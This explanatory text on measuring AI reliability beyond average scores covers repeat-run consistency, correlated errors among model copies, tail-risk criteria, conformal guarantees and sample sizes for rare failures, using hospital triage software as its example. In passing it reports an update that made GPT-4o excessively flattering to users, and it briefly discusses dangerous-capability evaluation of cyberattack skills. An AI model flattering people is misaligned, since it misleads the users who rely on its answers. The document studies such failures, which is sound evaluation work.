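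Changing the format of a test can matter even more. Bedi et al. (2025) took 68 multiple-choice medical questions and replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers". A candidate who understood the question should still be able to rule out the wrong options. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and by about 38 points for Llama 3.3. The new format is somewhat harder for people too, and Bedi et al. had no human comparison group, so the whole drop can't be attributed to models matching familiar patterns. But the large difference between models suggests that some relied on such patterns far more than others.

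A model's results can also vary when it is given the same input repeatedly. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that all of k runs succeed is p<sup>k</sup>. A model that passes a task 90% of the time will pass it eight times in a row only 43% of the time (0.9<sup>8</sup>). This matters for an agent that has to repeat the same job every day, or whose work has eight steps that must all go right.

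Researchers call the average of this quantity over many tasks pass^k. Yao et al. introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time on the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight runs on less than 25% of them. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight runs on only 2% of them. Its failures were therefore partly random and partly concentrated on tasks it could seldom do.

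The triage systems show that pass^k can miss a serious weakness on one type of case. If system A always fails on the same 5% of cases, it gets 95% of cases right all eight times. If it fails at random instead, the figure is 66%. System B, with random errors, reaches 83%. It therefore looks more dependable than the random version of A, although it would get only 1.5% of cases of its tenth type right all eight times.

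Recent models remain uneven even on work they do well. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) gave models 21 programming tasks in Rails, a framework for building websites, and ran each task three times. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of 63 runs and solved 20 tasks at least once, so the one task it never solved accounts for three of its five failures. If the failures had fallen at random among the runs, the chance of any task failing all three times would have been about 0.5%. Running the model again would fix the other two failures but not these three.

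OpenAI applied a harsher criterion in HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations with marking schemes written by doctors. Besides the average score, Arora et al. (2025) calculated the expected score of the worst of k answers to each conversation. OpenAI's o3 model scored 60% on average but roughly 40% when only the worst of 16 answers counted. A patient normally sees only one answer, but if a million people ask about the same symptom, many will get an answer at least that bad.

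### Whether newer models are more even

Weak areas have improved quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025 and rose to 15.8% with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, so the best score has risen more than sixteenfold in about a year.

Whether performance has also become more even depends on the measure. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of four-to-eight-hour tasks. By October, the rates were 46% and 35%. The gap grew slightly, from 10 percentage points to 11. But as a share of the success rate on the shorter tasks, the rate on the longer ones rose from 57% to 76%, which looks considerably more even.

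Some narrowing also happens automatically as a model's average rises, because a model that is right 99% of the time has little room to vary. It is therefore fairer to compare gains in reliability with gains in ability. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

A new model can even be worse than its predecessor at some tasks. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier Opus 5.5 on some benchmarks and only slightly better on others. Opus 5.5 still leads on two benchmarks in which a judge rates the finished work, and Mowshowitz prefers it for editing. A hospital that replaces its triage software with a better version should therefore repeat the test for every type of case.

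These results show that models' weak points are changing and mostly improving, but not that they are disappearing. You can't learn much about what a current model gets wrong from a test of a 2024 model, but the test does give good reason to expect that the current model also makes errors that its average doesn't reveal.

### Ten copies and ten colleagues

People also perform unevenly, and doing well on one medical case only weakly predicts doing well on the next. It is fair to ask why AI should face a stricter test than doctors, who get a licence based on a total score. The best answer is that weaknesses are distributed differently among licensed doctors than among copies of an approved AI system.

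Ten nurses might each perform like system B, except that each has a different weak type. If patients see a nurse at random, the team gets 95% right on every type, as system A does, even during an outbreak of fever among infants. A patient whose nurse is weak on the relevant type can ask a colleague, who will be right 99% of the time.

Ten copies of B also average 95%, but all ten are weak on the same type of case. Patients with that type have a 41% chance of a mistake whichever copy they see. Suppose this type makes up 5% of patients on ordinary days and 55% on outbreak days, which are one day in ten. The copies then make about 30 mistakes per 1,000 patients on ordinary days and 230 on outbreak days, which still averages 50.

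Statisticians describe this clustering with a correlation, ρ, between the errors on any two cases. If each of n cases goes wrong with probability p, the variance of the total number of errors is

np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

With n = 1,000 and p = 0.05, the expected total is 50 whatever the correlation. If ρ = 0, the standard deviation is √47.5, or about 7, so a total above 70 would be very unusual. If ρ = 0.2, the bracket becomes 200.8 and the standard deviation is about 98.

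Since no total can be below zero, a standard deviation of 98 around an average of 50 means that the total is usually small and occasionally very large. For instance, about one in five of the programs that pass a hospital's test might make 240 errors per 1,000 real patients while the rest make none, and the hospital would not know which kind it had bought.

Doctors vary in the same way, and a doctor's errors on different patients are correlated, but more patients depend on a single program than on a single doctor. The table is based on an assumed correlation of 0.2 between any two cases handled by the same person or program, and zero between cases handled by different people.

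| Who handles the 1,000 cases | Expected errors | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 doctors with one case each | 50 | 7 |
| 20 doctors with 50 cases each | 50 | 23 |
| One program with all the cases | 50 | 98 |

Installing one program everywhere is like choosing one newly licensed doctor at random and sending that doctor every patient. A licensing board can tolerate approving some weak doctors because each of them treats a small share of the public. If an authority approves a weak program that is widely used, far more patients are affected.

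The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, and the comparison favors doctors because it assumes that they make mistakes independently. Doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. For decades, most of them attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid, until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers. A second opinion would not have helped those patients. The correlation between doctors is therefore above zero, but it seems very unlikely to be as high as the correlation between identical programs.

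### Different models, similar mistakes

A hospital could try to get colleagues instead of copies by using models from several companies. How well this works depends on how often the models fail on the same cases. If two advisers are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 2.5 patients in 1,000. If their errors on the same patient have a correlation of 0.2, both will be wrong on about 12 in 1,000. Two copies that always give the same answer will both be wrong on 50 in 1,000.

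Kim et al. (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 language models. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, two models choosing at random among the wrong answers would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but large and accurate models made highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Goel et al. (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

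Faulty tests explain some of this. Gema et al. (2024) estimated that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a popular benchmark, contain errors. When the official answer is wrong, every good model will be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer. These cases make up a larger share of the best models' recorded errors because those models make few other mistakes. But shared training data and similar training methods plausibly cause real shared errors too, so a hospital would be unwise to assume that a second model gives an independent opinion.

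The evidence for combining people is better. Barnett et al. (2019) pooled the separate diagnoses of doctors and medical students on an online platform. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Zöller et al. (2025) found that doctors and language models together did better on more than 2,100 written cases than either did alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. A nurse may therefore be a more useful check on triage software than a second program, even one that is more accurate than the nurse.

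Checking also takes less work if the software gives a good indication of when it might be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found two systems with almost equal accuracy, but to reach the same reliability, people had to review 39% of one system's cases and only 30% of the other's.

### What is easier with software

Copies also have the advantage that they can be tested more thoroughly than people. A doctor answers a few hundred questions in each part of a licensing examination, while a hospital can run a program on 100,000 old cases over a weekend. Clustered errors are most dangerous when nobody knows about the weakness beforehand. If the hospital finds that B is right in only 59% of cases of the tenth type, it can send all of those cases to a nurse. Nobody could test ten nurses thoroughly enough to reassign each one's weakest types of case in the same way.

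Software doesn't get tired either. Linder et al. (2014) found that doctors' odds of prescribing antibiotics for respiratory infections were 26% higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. A language model's answers can get worse when a conversation or set of documents is very long, which is partly equivalent to fatigue, but a hospital can avoid much of this by starting a new conversation for each case.

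Developers can also correct every copy at once, whereas a medical authority that changes its advice may wait years for doctors to follow it. But an update can spread a mistake almost as quickly as a correction. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the company's routine tests had looked good. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

A hospital may not know that its software has changed. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) lists silent updates by suppliers among the causes of failures in use. In 53% of 36 documented incidents, the organization's monitoring did not reveal the failure. The paper also cites a system that would have passed five successive checks with a pass mark of 85%, because its accuracy stayed between 86% and 88%, while the variety of its answers fell by a factor of 6.5.

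In principle, a shared fault should be easier to find than the scattered faults of individuals because it causes the same errors in many places, but someone has to compare those places. Bajaj counts the British Post Office's Horizon system among AI failures, although it was ordinary accounting software. From 1999 it produced false shortfalls in branch accounts, and more than 700 people who ran branches were wrongly prosecuted. The Post Office treated the shortfalls as separate cases of dishonesty or carelessness and told many of the accused that nobody else was having problems. Hospitals could repeat this mistake with triage software. A hospital that sees three wrong answers about feverish infants in a year may attribute them to chance, but a regulator that collected reports from 200 such hospitals would see 600 wrong answers.

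## Criteria that use the whole distribution or its tail

A hospital that knows a system has a weak spot must still decide how much it should count. Statisticians, economists and machine-learning researchers have proposed several rules for this. Each starts from a loss, a number that is higher when a result is worse. For a triage system, a convenient loss is the error rate on a case type. System A has an error rate of 5% on all ten types, while System B has 1% on nine types and 41% on the tenth.

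### A minimum for every case type

The simplest rule uses only worst-group performance, the accuracy on the case type where a system does worst. If a<sub>k</sub> is the accuracy on type k, a hospital with a 90% standard requires

min(a<sub>1</sub>, …, a<sub>10</sub>) ≥ 90%.

A passes with 95%, and B fails with 59%.

The other nine results have no effect on the score. A system that was right 59% of the time on every type would score the same as B, although it would make 410 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of 50. The score also doesn't depend on how common the worst type is. If only one patient in 10,000 had B's weak type, B would still fail, and everyone else would lose its advice. That may be the right decision if the rare type is meningitis, but probably not if it is an unusual rash.

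### Quantiles and tail averages

A hospital can take frequency into account with a quantile, the loss that a stated share of cases does not exceed:

q(β) = the smallest x for which at least a share β of cases have a loss of x or less.

In finance, a quantile of the loss distribution is called the "value at risk", and the 5% strength rule for concrete also uses a quantile. B looks better than A at the 90% quantile, where its error rate is 1%, because nine of its ten types have that rate, and A's is 5%. At the 95% quantile, B's error rate is 41% and A's is still 5%, so a small change in the cut-off reverses the ranking. A quantile also does not measure the losses beyond it. If B got every case of the tenth type wrong, its 90% quantile would still be 1%.

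*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) suggests averaging the quantiles over a range when nobody can justify an exact cut-off. B's quantiles between 85% and 95% average 21%.

The tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR), covers everything beyond the cut-off. It is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR<sub>α</sub> = (1/α) ∫ q(β) dβ, with β running from 1 − α to 1.

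For A, this is always 5%. For B, it is 41% when α is at most 0.1 and 1% + 4%/α when α is larger.

| Criterion, applied to error rates by case type | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 5% | 5% |
| Worst type | 5% | 41% |
| 90% quantile | 5% | 1% |
| 95% quantile | 5% | 41% |
| Tail average, worst tenth | 5% | 41% |
| Tail average, worst fifth | 5% | 21% |
| Tail average, worst half | 5% | 9% |

B's accuracy is 59% over its worst tenth, 79% over its worst fifth and 91% over its worst half. Only the last would pass a 90% standard, so the hospital has to defend its choice of α.

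Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) give α a practical meaning in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*. The tail average over the worst fifth is also the worst possible average for any group that makes up at least a fifth of patients. It therefore limits how bad the average can get when the mix of patients changes. At the clinic where B's weak type makes up 30% of patients, that type is three times as common as usual, which corresponds to α = 1/3. The formula then gives an error rate of 13%, which matches the 87% accuracy calculated directly.

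A hospital that can't settle on a value of α can instead set the highest loss it will accept and calculate the smallest group size for which a system stays within that limit, as Li and colleagues do. With a limit of 10% errors, B is acceptable only for groups that make up at least 44% of patients, while A is acceptable for groups of any size. This figure is easier to explain to a hospital board than a tail average. The calculation still assumes that the error rate on each type stays the same and only the mix changes.

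### When an answer is only right or wrong

These calculations used error rates for whole case types. Applied to single cases, the tail average tells the hospital almost nothing. Suppose each system makes 50 mistakes on 1,000 cases. The worst tenth consists of 100 cases, namely the 50 mistakes and any 50 correct answers, so the tail average is 50% for both A and B. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give the general formula for a system that always answers the same case in the same way:

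CVaR<sub>α</sub> = min(1, average error rate / α).

For a yes-or-no loss, the average already determines the result. Quantiles have the same problem because, as *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) points out, every quantile of such a loss is 0 or 1.

The hospital can avoid this by grouping cases, as above, or by using a graded loss such as hours of delay. It can also run each case many times and use the failure rate on that case as the loss. This distinguishes the two versions of A, which look the same in a single run. The version that always fails on the same 5% of cases averages a 50% failure rate over its worst tenth of cases, while the version that fails at random averages 5%.

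Zhai and colleagues prove that a randomized system never has a higher average error in the tail than a deterministic one with the same average accuracy. They build on this by training several models and picking one at random for each case. If five models are each 90% accurate and at least four are right on any given case, the average error over the worst tenth of cases falls from 100% for a single model to 20%.

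But this only spreads the risk of a wrong answer more evenly, so that no patient is certain to get one. It does not reduce the number of patients who do. This is fairer, and it makes rerunning a case useful, but a hospital that reported it as an improvement in safety would be misleading people.

### Severity and attitudes to risk

A missed heart attack and an unnecessary appointment both count as one error in the calculations so far. Expected loss can weight mistakes by the harm they do:

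E[L] = Σ p<sub>k</sub>e<sub>k</sub>s<sub>k</sub>,

where p<sub>k</sub> is the share of patients with case type k, e<sub>k</sub> is the error rate and s<sub>k</sub> is the average harm from a mistake. Suppose a mistake on any of the first nine types does one unit of harm. If a mistake on the tenth does ten units, the expected loss per patient is 0.095 for A and 0.419 for B. If it does only a tenth of a unit, the figures are 0.046 and 0.013, and B is much the better system. Under a minimum for every type, B fails in both situations.

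Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to authorize AI systems, breaks expected loss down further:

E[L] = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × E[severity, given harm].

B gives a wrong answer about the tenth type to 4.1% of all patients. If each such answer delayed treatment by eight hours, the expected delay would be about 20 minutes per patient. A nurse who caught three quarters of the mistakes in time would cut this to five minutes, but the count of B's errors would not change. The formula leaves out harm from misuse and from systems that work as intended, which Srivastava treats separately.

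A five-minute average also does not show that about one patient in 100 waits eight hours and the rest do not wait at all. Whether this matters is partly a question of values. Suppose system C delays every patient by half an hour, while system D delays 5% of patients by eight hours and does not delay the rest.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| Expected delay | 30 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Tail average, worst tenth | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

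D has a shorter expected delay than C but a much longer tail average. Someone who chooses D is risk-neutral and counts an hour of waiting the same whether one patient bears it or twenty share it. Someone who chooses C gives priority to the patients who do worst. Li and colleagues connect this priority with the philosopher John Rawls's argument that inequalities should benefit the worst-off.

Some of this disagreement disappears when the hospital measures harm instead of time. An eight-hour delay is 16 times as long as a half-hour delay, but if it does more than 20 times as much harm, C also has the lower expected harm. This is very likely for a stroke or a heart attack. A tail average may therefore be a rough substitute for severity weights that nobody has worked out, and there is less reason to use it where good weights exist.

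The choice of criterion may not matter much in practice. Snell and colleagues adjusted a program that lists the objects in photographs, once for the lowest guaranteed average loss and once for the lowest guaranteed tail average. The two criteria selected different settings, but aiming at the tail lowered the bound on the tail average by only 4%, from 0.472 to 0.453, and raised the bound on the overall average by about a fifth, from 0.088 to 0.107.

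### Separate limits for each hazard

Severity weights require someone to state how many needless appointments are as bad as one death. An authority can avoid this by setting a limit for each hazard:

L<sub>j</sub> ≤ t<sub>j</sub> for every hazard j,

where L<sub>j</sub> is the loss from hazard j and t<sub>j</sub> is the most that the authority will tolerate. This is conjunctive scoring with a different pass mark for each part. Srivastava recommends it, rejects any combined score and adds absolute prohibitions that no benefit can outweigh. (Srivastava also says that nobody has tested whether the method improves decisions.) Bajaj similarly proposes different acceptable failure rates for different classes of use, from critical decisions to experiments.

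With limits like these, B can pass even though A fails. Suppose the hospital allows 2% errors on each of nine dangerous case types and 45% on the tenth type, minor skin complaints. B stays within every limit, while A exceeds nine of them. If the tenth type is instead fever in infants, and its limit is also 2%, both systems fail.

A mixture of systems may meet every limit when no single system does. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (Choo, Goldberg and Teh, 2026) studies approval processes in which each party has its own minimum standard and answers only yes or no. It shows that choosing between systems at random can satisfy every party even if each system would be rejected on its own. If the limits were 3% for the first nine types and 25% for the tenth, A and B would both fail, but sending each patient to one of them at random would meet both limits, with error rates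 of 3% and 23%.

This is a strange way to meet a safety standard, because half the patients with the weak type would still get B's advice. If the hospital can recognize that type in advance, it should send those patients to A and everyone else to B. The error rates are then 5% for the weak type and 1% for everyone else, which gives 14 mistakes per 1,000 patients instead of 50.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 20 hazards harms 1% of patients, the total share harmed could be anywhere from 1%, if the same patients suffer all of them, to 20%, if no patient suffers more than one. An authority therefore needs an overall limit as well as a limit for each hazard. Aviation regulators derived their limit for each catastrophic failure from an overall limit of this kind.

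### Dominance

Sometimes the hospital doesn't have to choose among these criteria, because one system is at least as good at every level of loss. If F<sub>A</sub>(x) is the share of cases on which A's loss is x or less, then A stochastically dominates B when

F<sub>A</sub>(x) ≥ F<sub>B</sub>(x) for every x.

Snell and colleagues prove that if one system dominates another, it is at least as good by every measure that is a weighted average of quantiles, including the ordinary average and the tail average for any α. A system that is right 97% of the time on every type dominates A. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because B has more cases with an error rate of at most 1% (90% versus none), but A has more with an error rate of at most 5% (100% versus 90%).

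A weaker form, second-order dominance, requires only that a system's tail average be at least as good as the other system's for every α. A passes this test against B because its tail average is always 5%, while B's ranges from 5% to 41%. Anyone who thinks that concentrated failures are no better than evenly spread ones, and that mistakes on all ten types are equally serious, should therefore prefer A.

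Dominance only compares two systems, so it does not show that either is good enough. It also compares sorted losses, regardless of which patients bear them. Suppose an update to B fixed the weak type but made chest pain a new one, with a 40% error rate. The new version would dominate the old one, yet patients with chest pain would be far worse off.

### From test results to guarantees

All these figures describe true performance, but a hospital has only a sample. Quantile risk control, the method of Snell and colleagues, bounds the whole distribution at once. The examiner sorts the test losses from lowest to highest and, for each one, calculates a cautious estimate of the share of future cases that will be no worse. These estimates form a pessimistic curve. With a chosen confidence, such as 95%, the true curve is at least as good everywhere, so any quantile or tail average read off the pessimistic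 curve is an upper bound on the true one.

For example, suppose the longest delay in 100 test cases was six hours. The hospital can be 95% confident that at least 97% of future delays will be six hours or less, whatever the shape of the distribution. The test gives very little information about the remaining 3%, so bounding the tail average also requires an assumption about the longest possible delay.

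Because the bounds cover the whole curve, a regulator can choose a different measure afterwards without invalidating them, but the guarantees for the tail are loose. In the photograph task, the best guarantee for the average loss was 0.055, close to the actual loss of 0.048. For the tail average, the best guarantee was 0.419, while the actual value was 0.207. One older method could guarantee only 1.0, the worst possible loss. *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (2026) also reports that this approach often overestimates risk, and describes later methods with tighter bounds. A regulator that relied on loose bounds would refuse some systems that are good enough.

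Conformal risk control is for systems with an adjustable level of caution. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, call this setting λ. In triage, λ could be how readily the software passes a case to a nurse. The loss could be 1 if the software sends an emergency to the ordinary queue without a nurse seeing it, and 0 otherwise. The hospital tries each setting on n old cases and picks the least cautious one for which

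(L<sub>1</sub>(λ) + … + L<sub>n</sub>(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B here is the largest possible loss and α is the acceptable average loss. With 999 cases, a largest loss of 1 and a target of 2%, the software may miss at most 19 emergencies in the test. The chance that it misses one with the next patient is then no more than 2%.

The guarantee is an average over possible sets of test cases, so the result at a particular hospital can exceed the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to software that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss no more than 10% of the polyp on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many of the individual results must therefore have been above 10%.

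The method also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Passing more cases to a nurse meets this condition as long as it doesn't make the nurse careless. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to some losses that can rise, and applies it to predictions of reoffending across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

A guarantee about average loss can hold even if all the loss falls on one type of case, so the hospital would have to run the procedure separately for each type. It can also run it separately for each hazard. *CARE* (2026) uses one control for false statements in medical summaries and another for omissions, so a summary can't look safe merely because it leaves nearly everything out.

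Both methods assume that future cases resemble the test cases. Conformal risk control specifically requires exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the old cases and the new one does not depend on their order. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that this condition may not hold in practice and develops a version for data that do not meet it. An outbreak of the tenth type would raise system B's error rate, regardless of any guarantee based on ordinary days. Separate guarantees for each type would still hold during the outbreak, but not if a new disease appeared or nurses changed how they describe symptoms.

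When nobody can justify an assumed distribution of losses, Srivastava recommends working through a severe but plausible scenario instead of reporting tail figures. The outbreak is suitable because the hospital can calculate what would happen without knowing how likely an outbreak is.

### Predicting success case by case

A list of case types helps only with cases that fit one of them. A more ambitious approach rates each task by what it demands and uses those ratings to predict whether a system will succeed. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, rate tasks on 18 scales. Most of these cover abilities, such as logical reasoning and picking out relevant information, or areas of knowledge. Each runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above. GPT-4o applied the written rating rules to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks,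 and its ratings agreed well with those of five people. The rated question set is called ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

The researchers then ran 15 language models on the questions and plotted each model's success rate against the level of demand. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it succeeds half the time, and its 18 abilities form a capability profile. Unlike an average, a profile should change little when the test gets harder. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the example of a Llama model that answered 62% of a set of science questions correctly. Repeating the hardest questions 500 times would lower its score to below 40%, but its estimated ability would still be 4.3.

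Profiles also help explain uneven scores. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on a benchmark of school mathematics problems, 59.1% on a set of advanced science questions and 13.3% on hard olympiad problems, although all three supposedly test reasoning. The olympiad problems demand more reasoning, and the science questions demand specialist knowledge. MedCalcBench, intended to test medical calculation, turned out to measure mostly whether a model could find the right details in a long text.

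Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each language model to predict its individual results, using only the demand ratings and past successes and failures. They measured accuracy by pairing a question the language model got right with one it got wrong, and checking how often the predicted chance of success was higher for the one it got right. Guessing would give 50%, as would predicting the language model's average score for every question.

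| Questions | Correct ordering | Average error in predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to those used in training | 84% | 1 percentage point |
| From new tasks | 81% | 2 percentage points |
| From new benchmarks | 75% | 4 percentage points |

These results are good enough to help decide which cases to send to a person, but not to authorize a system on unfamiliar work, because on new benchmarks the prediction puts one pair in four in the wrong order. The language models tested were much weaker than today's best. The set has few questions at level 5 or above, so it would probably need harder ones to distinguish current models.

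If system B does badly on fevers in infants because parents give long, confused histories, a profile could reveal the weakness and predict trouble with confused elderly patients. But if B does badly because its training data contained few infants, the 18 scales might show nothing unusual. An ability estimate, like METR's time horizon, is based on a 50% success rate, which is far too low for a hospital. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds propensities, a model's tendencies, to the abilities that such profiles measure.

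Outsiders can make predictions like these only if developers publish enough data. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (2023), Burnell and colleagues called for results on every test item instead of averages alone. With B's individual results, a clinic could recalculate its accuracy for the clinic's own patients, or look for poor performance in groups the developer had never considered. Published questions can end up in training data, but a developer can reduce this problem by releasing the result and a description of each item while keeping the question secret.

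### Choosing the groups

All the calculations for A and B, except the right-or-wrong one, relied on ten predefined case types. Grouping the cases differently could change the results considerably. If the hospital reported only on adults and children, with five types each, B would score 99% for adults and 91% for children, and would pass a 90% minimum for both.

Even ten types may be too coarse. B's 59% on feverish infants could be the average of 99% for those over three months old and 19% for an equal number of younger ones. B's advice would then be worse than a coin toss for the younger babies, and this would not show in the 59%, just as B's result on the tenth type did not show in the overall average.

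But a hospital that divides its patients too finely has too few cases in each group. Suppose it combines ten case types, five age bands, two sexes and ten first languages. That makes 1,000 groups, so a test with 10,000 cases has about ten in each. System A's true accuracy is 95% in every group, but by chance it would score 80% or less in about 86 of them. Its worst score would probably be 60% or less, which is about as bad as B's weak type.

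A sensible compromise is to name a few groups before the test, based on which mistakes would be dangerous, and then search the results for others. The hospital must check any group it finds on new cases. If it retested A's 86 suspicious groups with ten new cases each, only about seven would again score 80% or less. The authority should also help choose the groups, since a developer who chooses them after seeing the results can merge a weak group with a strong one.

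Naming groups in advance is hard because weaknesses can depend on combinations of characteristics. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and found that its errors varied far more across combinations of age and race than across either alone. Instead of listing groups, they choose characteristics and a minimum group size. They train a second model on part of the data to predict the loss from a patient's characteristics, then average the worst predicted losses in the rest of the data and correct for errors in the prediction. For the warfarin data, they suggest a minimum size of 5%, the share of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over.

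This replaces the choice of groups with two other choices. If the characteristics leave out age, the method cannot detect poor performance on young babies. If they include so much detail that every patient is unique, each group contains one case, and for right-or-wrong answers the tail average again depends only on the overall average.

### The upper tail

For a hazard gate, evaluators can apply the same formulas to success instead of failure. Suppose A's and B's ten error rates were two models' success rates at ten kinds of cyberattack. Both models would average 5%, but the highest success rate would be 5% for the first model and 41% for the second. The highest fifth of their rates would average 5% and 21%.

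The maximum is usually the right figure, because a tail average over the best fifth makes sense only if something prevents attackers from concentrating on what works best. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one success rises to 23% for the first model and 93% for the second. Evaluators should also weight each kind of attack by the harm it could do, because a model that reliably defaces websites may be less dangerous than one that occasionally shuts down a power grid.

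Dominance could help with decisions about whether to release a model. If a model that anyone can already download is at least as good at every kind of attack, a new model probably adds little danger. Evaluators would have to compare the two models attack by attack, because a model with a new dangerous skill could still look no more dangerous if they compared only the sorted scores.

Guarantees are harder to justify for hazard gates than for triage, because attackers look for whatever the evaluators failed to test, while patients' symptoms don't depend on the hospital's software. Srivastava therefore treats a result about misuse as valid only for the version tested and the effort the testers put in.

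## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

A hospital may tolerate triage software that sometimes misjudges a sprained ankle but want it to miss fewer than one heart attack in 1,000. Most tests are far too small to show that it does. If the software catches all ten heart attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a share p of cases, and the hospital tests it on n independent cases drawn at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find out how bad the system could be despite a clean result, the hospital looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

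(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after n tests without a failure, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The exact formula is better when n is very small. For ten tests without a failure, it gives 26% instead of 30%.

Claiming with 95% confidence that a system fails in fewer than one in 1,000 cases therefore takes 2,995 tests without a failure. Making the same claim for each of 50 case types takes 50 times as many, or 149,750. Even then, the 95% confidence applies to each type separately. If all 50 types failed once in 1,000 cases, two or three would probably pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all 50 claims together, the hospital needs 6,905 tests of each type without a failure, about 345,000 in total.

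Requiring zero failures can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 10,000 cases, a tenth of the rate the hospital allows, has a 74% chance of a clean result on one type and about a one in three million chance of a clean result on all 50. The hospital should therefore decide in advance how many failures to allow and run a larger test. The upper bound on the failure rate is about 4.7/n after one failure in n tests and 6.3/n after two. With 6,300 tests and two failures allowed, the same system has a 97% chance of passing on any one type.

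### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation regulators allow a catastrophic failure condition no more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, testing this directly would take three billion flight hours without a failure. That is 342,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 342 years for a thousand.

Butler and Finelli worked through this problem at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Their target was stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met it would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

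Developers can try to get around the problem by correcting each bug they find, plotting the falling failure rate and extending the line. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first correction and on 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 corrections, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

The other approach is to have several teams write the program separately and use the output that most versions produce. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, and their failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A short test can't rule out shared failures either. If they happened once in ten million hours,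 a century of testing would have a 92% chance of missing them.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a computer can test an input in a tenth of a second, meeting their target takes only 1.3 years of testing. Triage software partly fits, since a computer can run through old cases much faster than patients arrive. However, someone also has to determine the right answer to each case, which usually takes longer than running the software.

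Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability and watches it run for t hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another s hours is then

t / (t + s).

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. To have an even chance of surviving a billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failing. A stronger claim after a short test needs other evidence, such as the developer's record, but records are usually short. If a method has produced ten sufficiently reliable programs out of ten, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11/12 chance that the next one will be sufficiently reliable too, which is far too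 low to support a claim about very rare failures.

This is a limit on what tests can show, so software may be much more reliable than anyone can prove beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini mention US telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but people learned this from running many copies for years. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they merely follow a standard. Ashmore accepts that measurement won't be practical in every case. This is compatible with Butler and Finelli's exception, and both suggest that an authority should ask for a measured failure rate where the target is modest and look for other evidence where it is extreme.

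### Miles without a driver

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for RAND, a US research organization. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles driven in the US. The table gives the miles driverless cars would have to drive to support each of three claims with 95% confidence.

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries |
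|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The true rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
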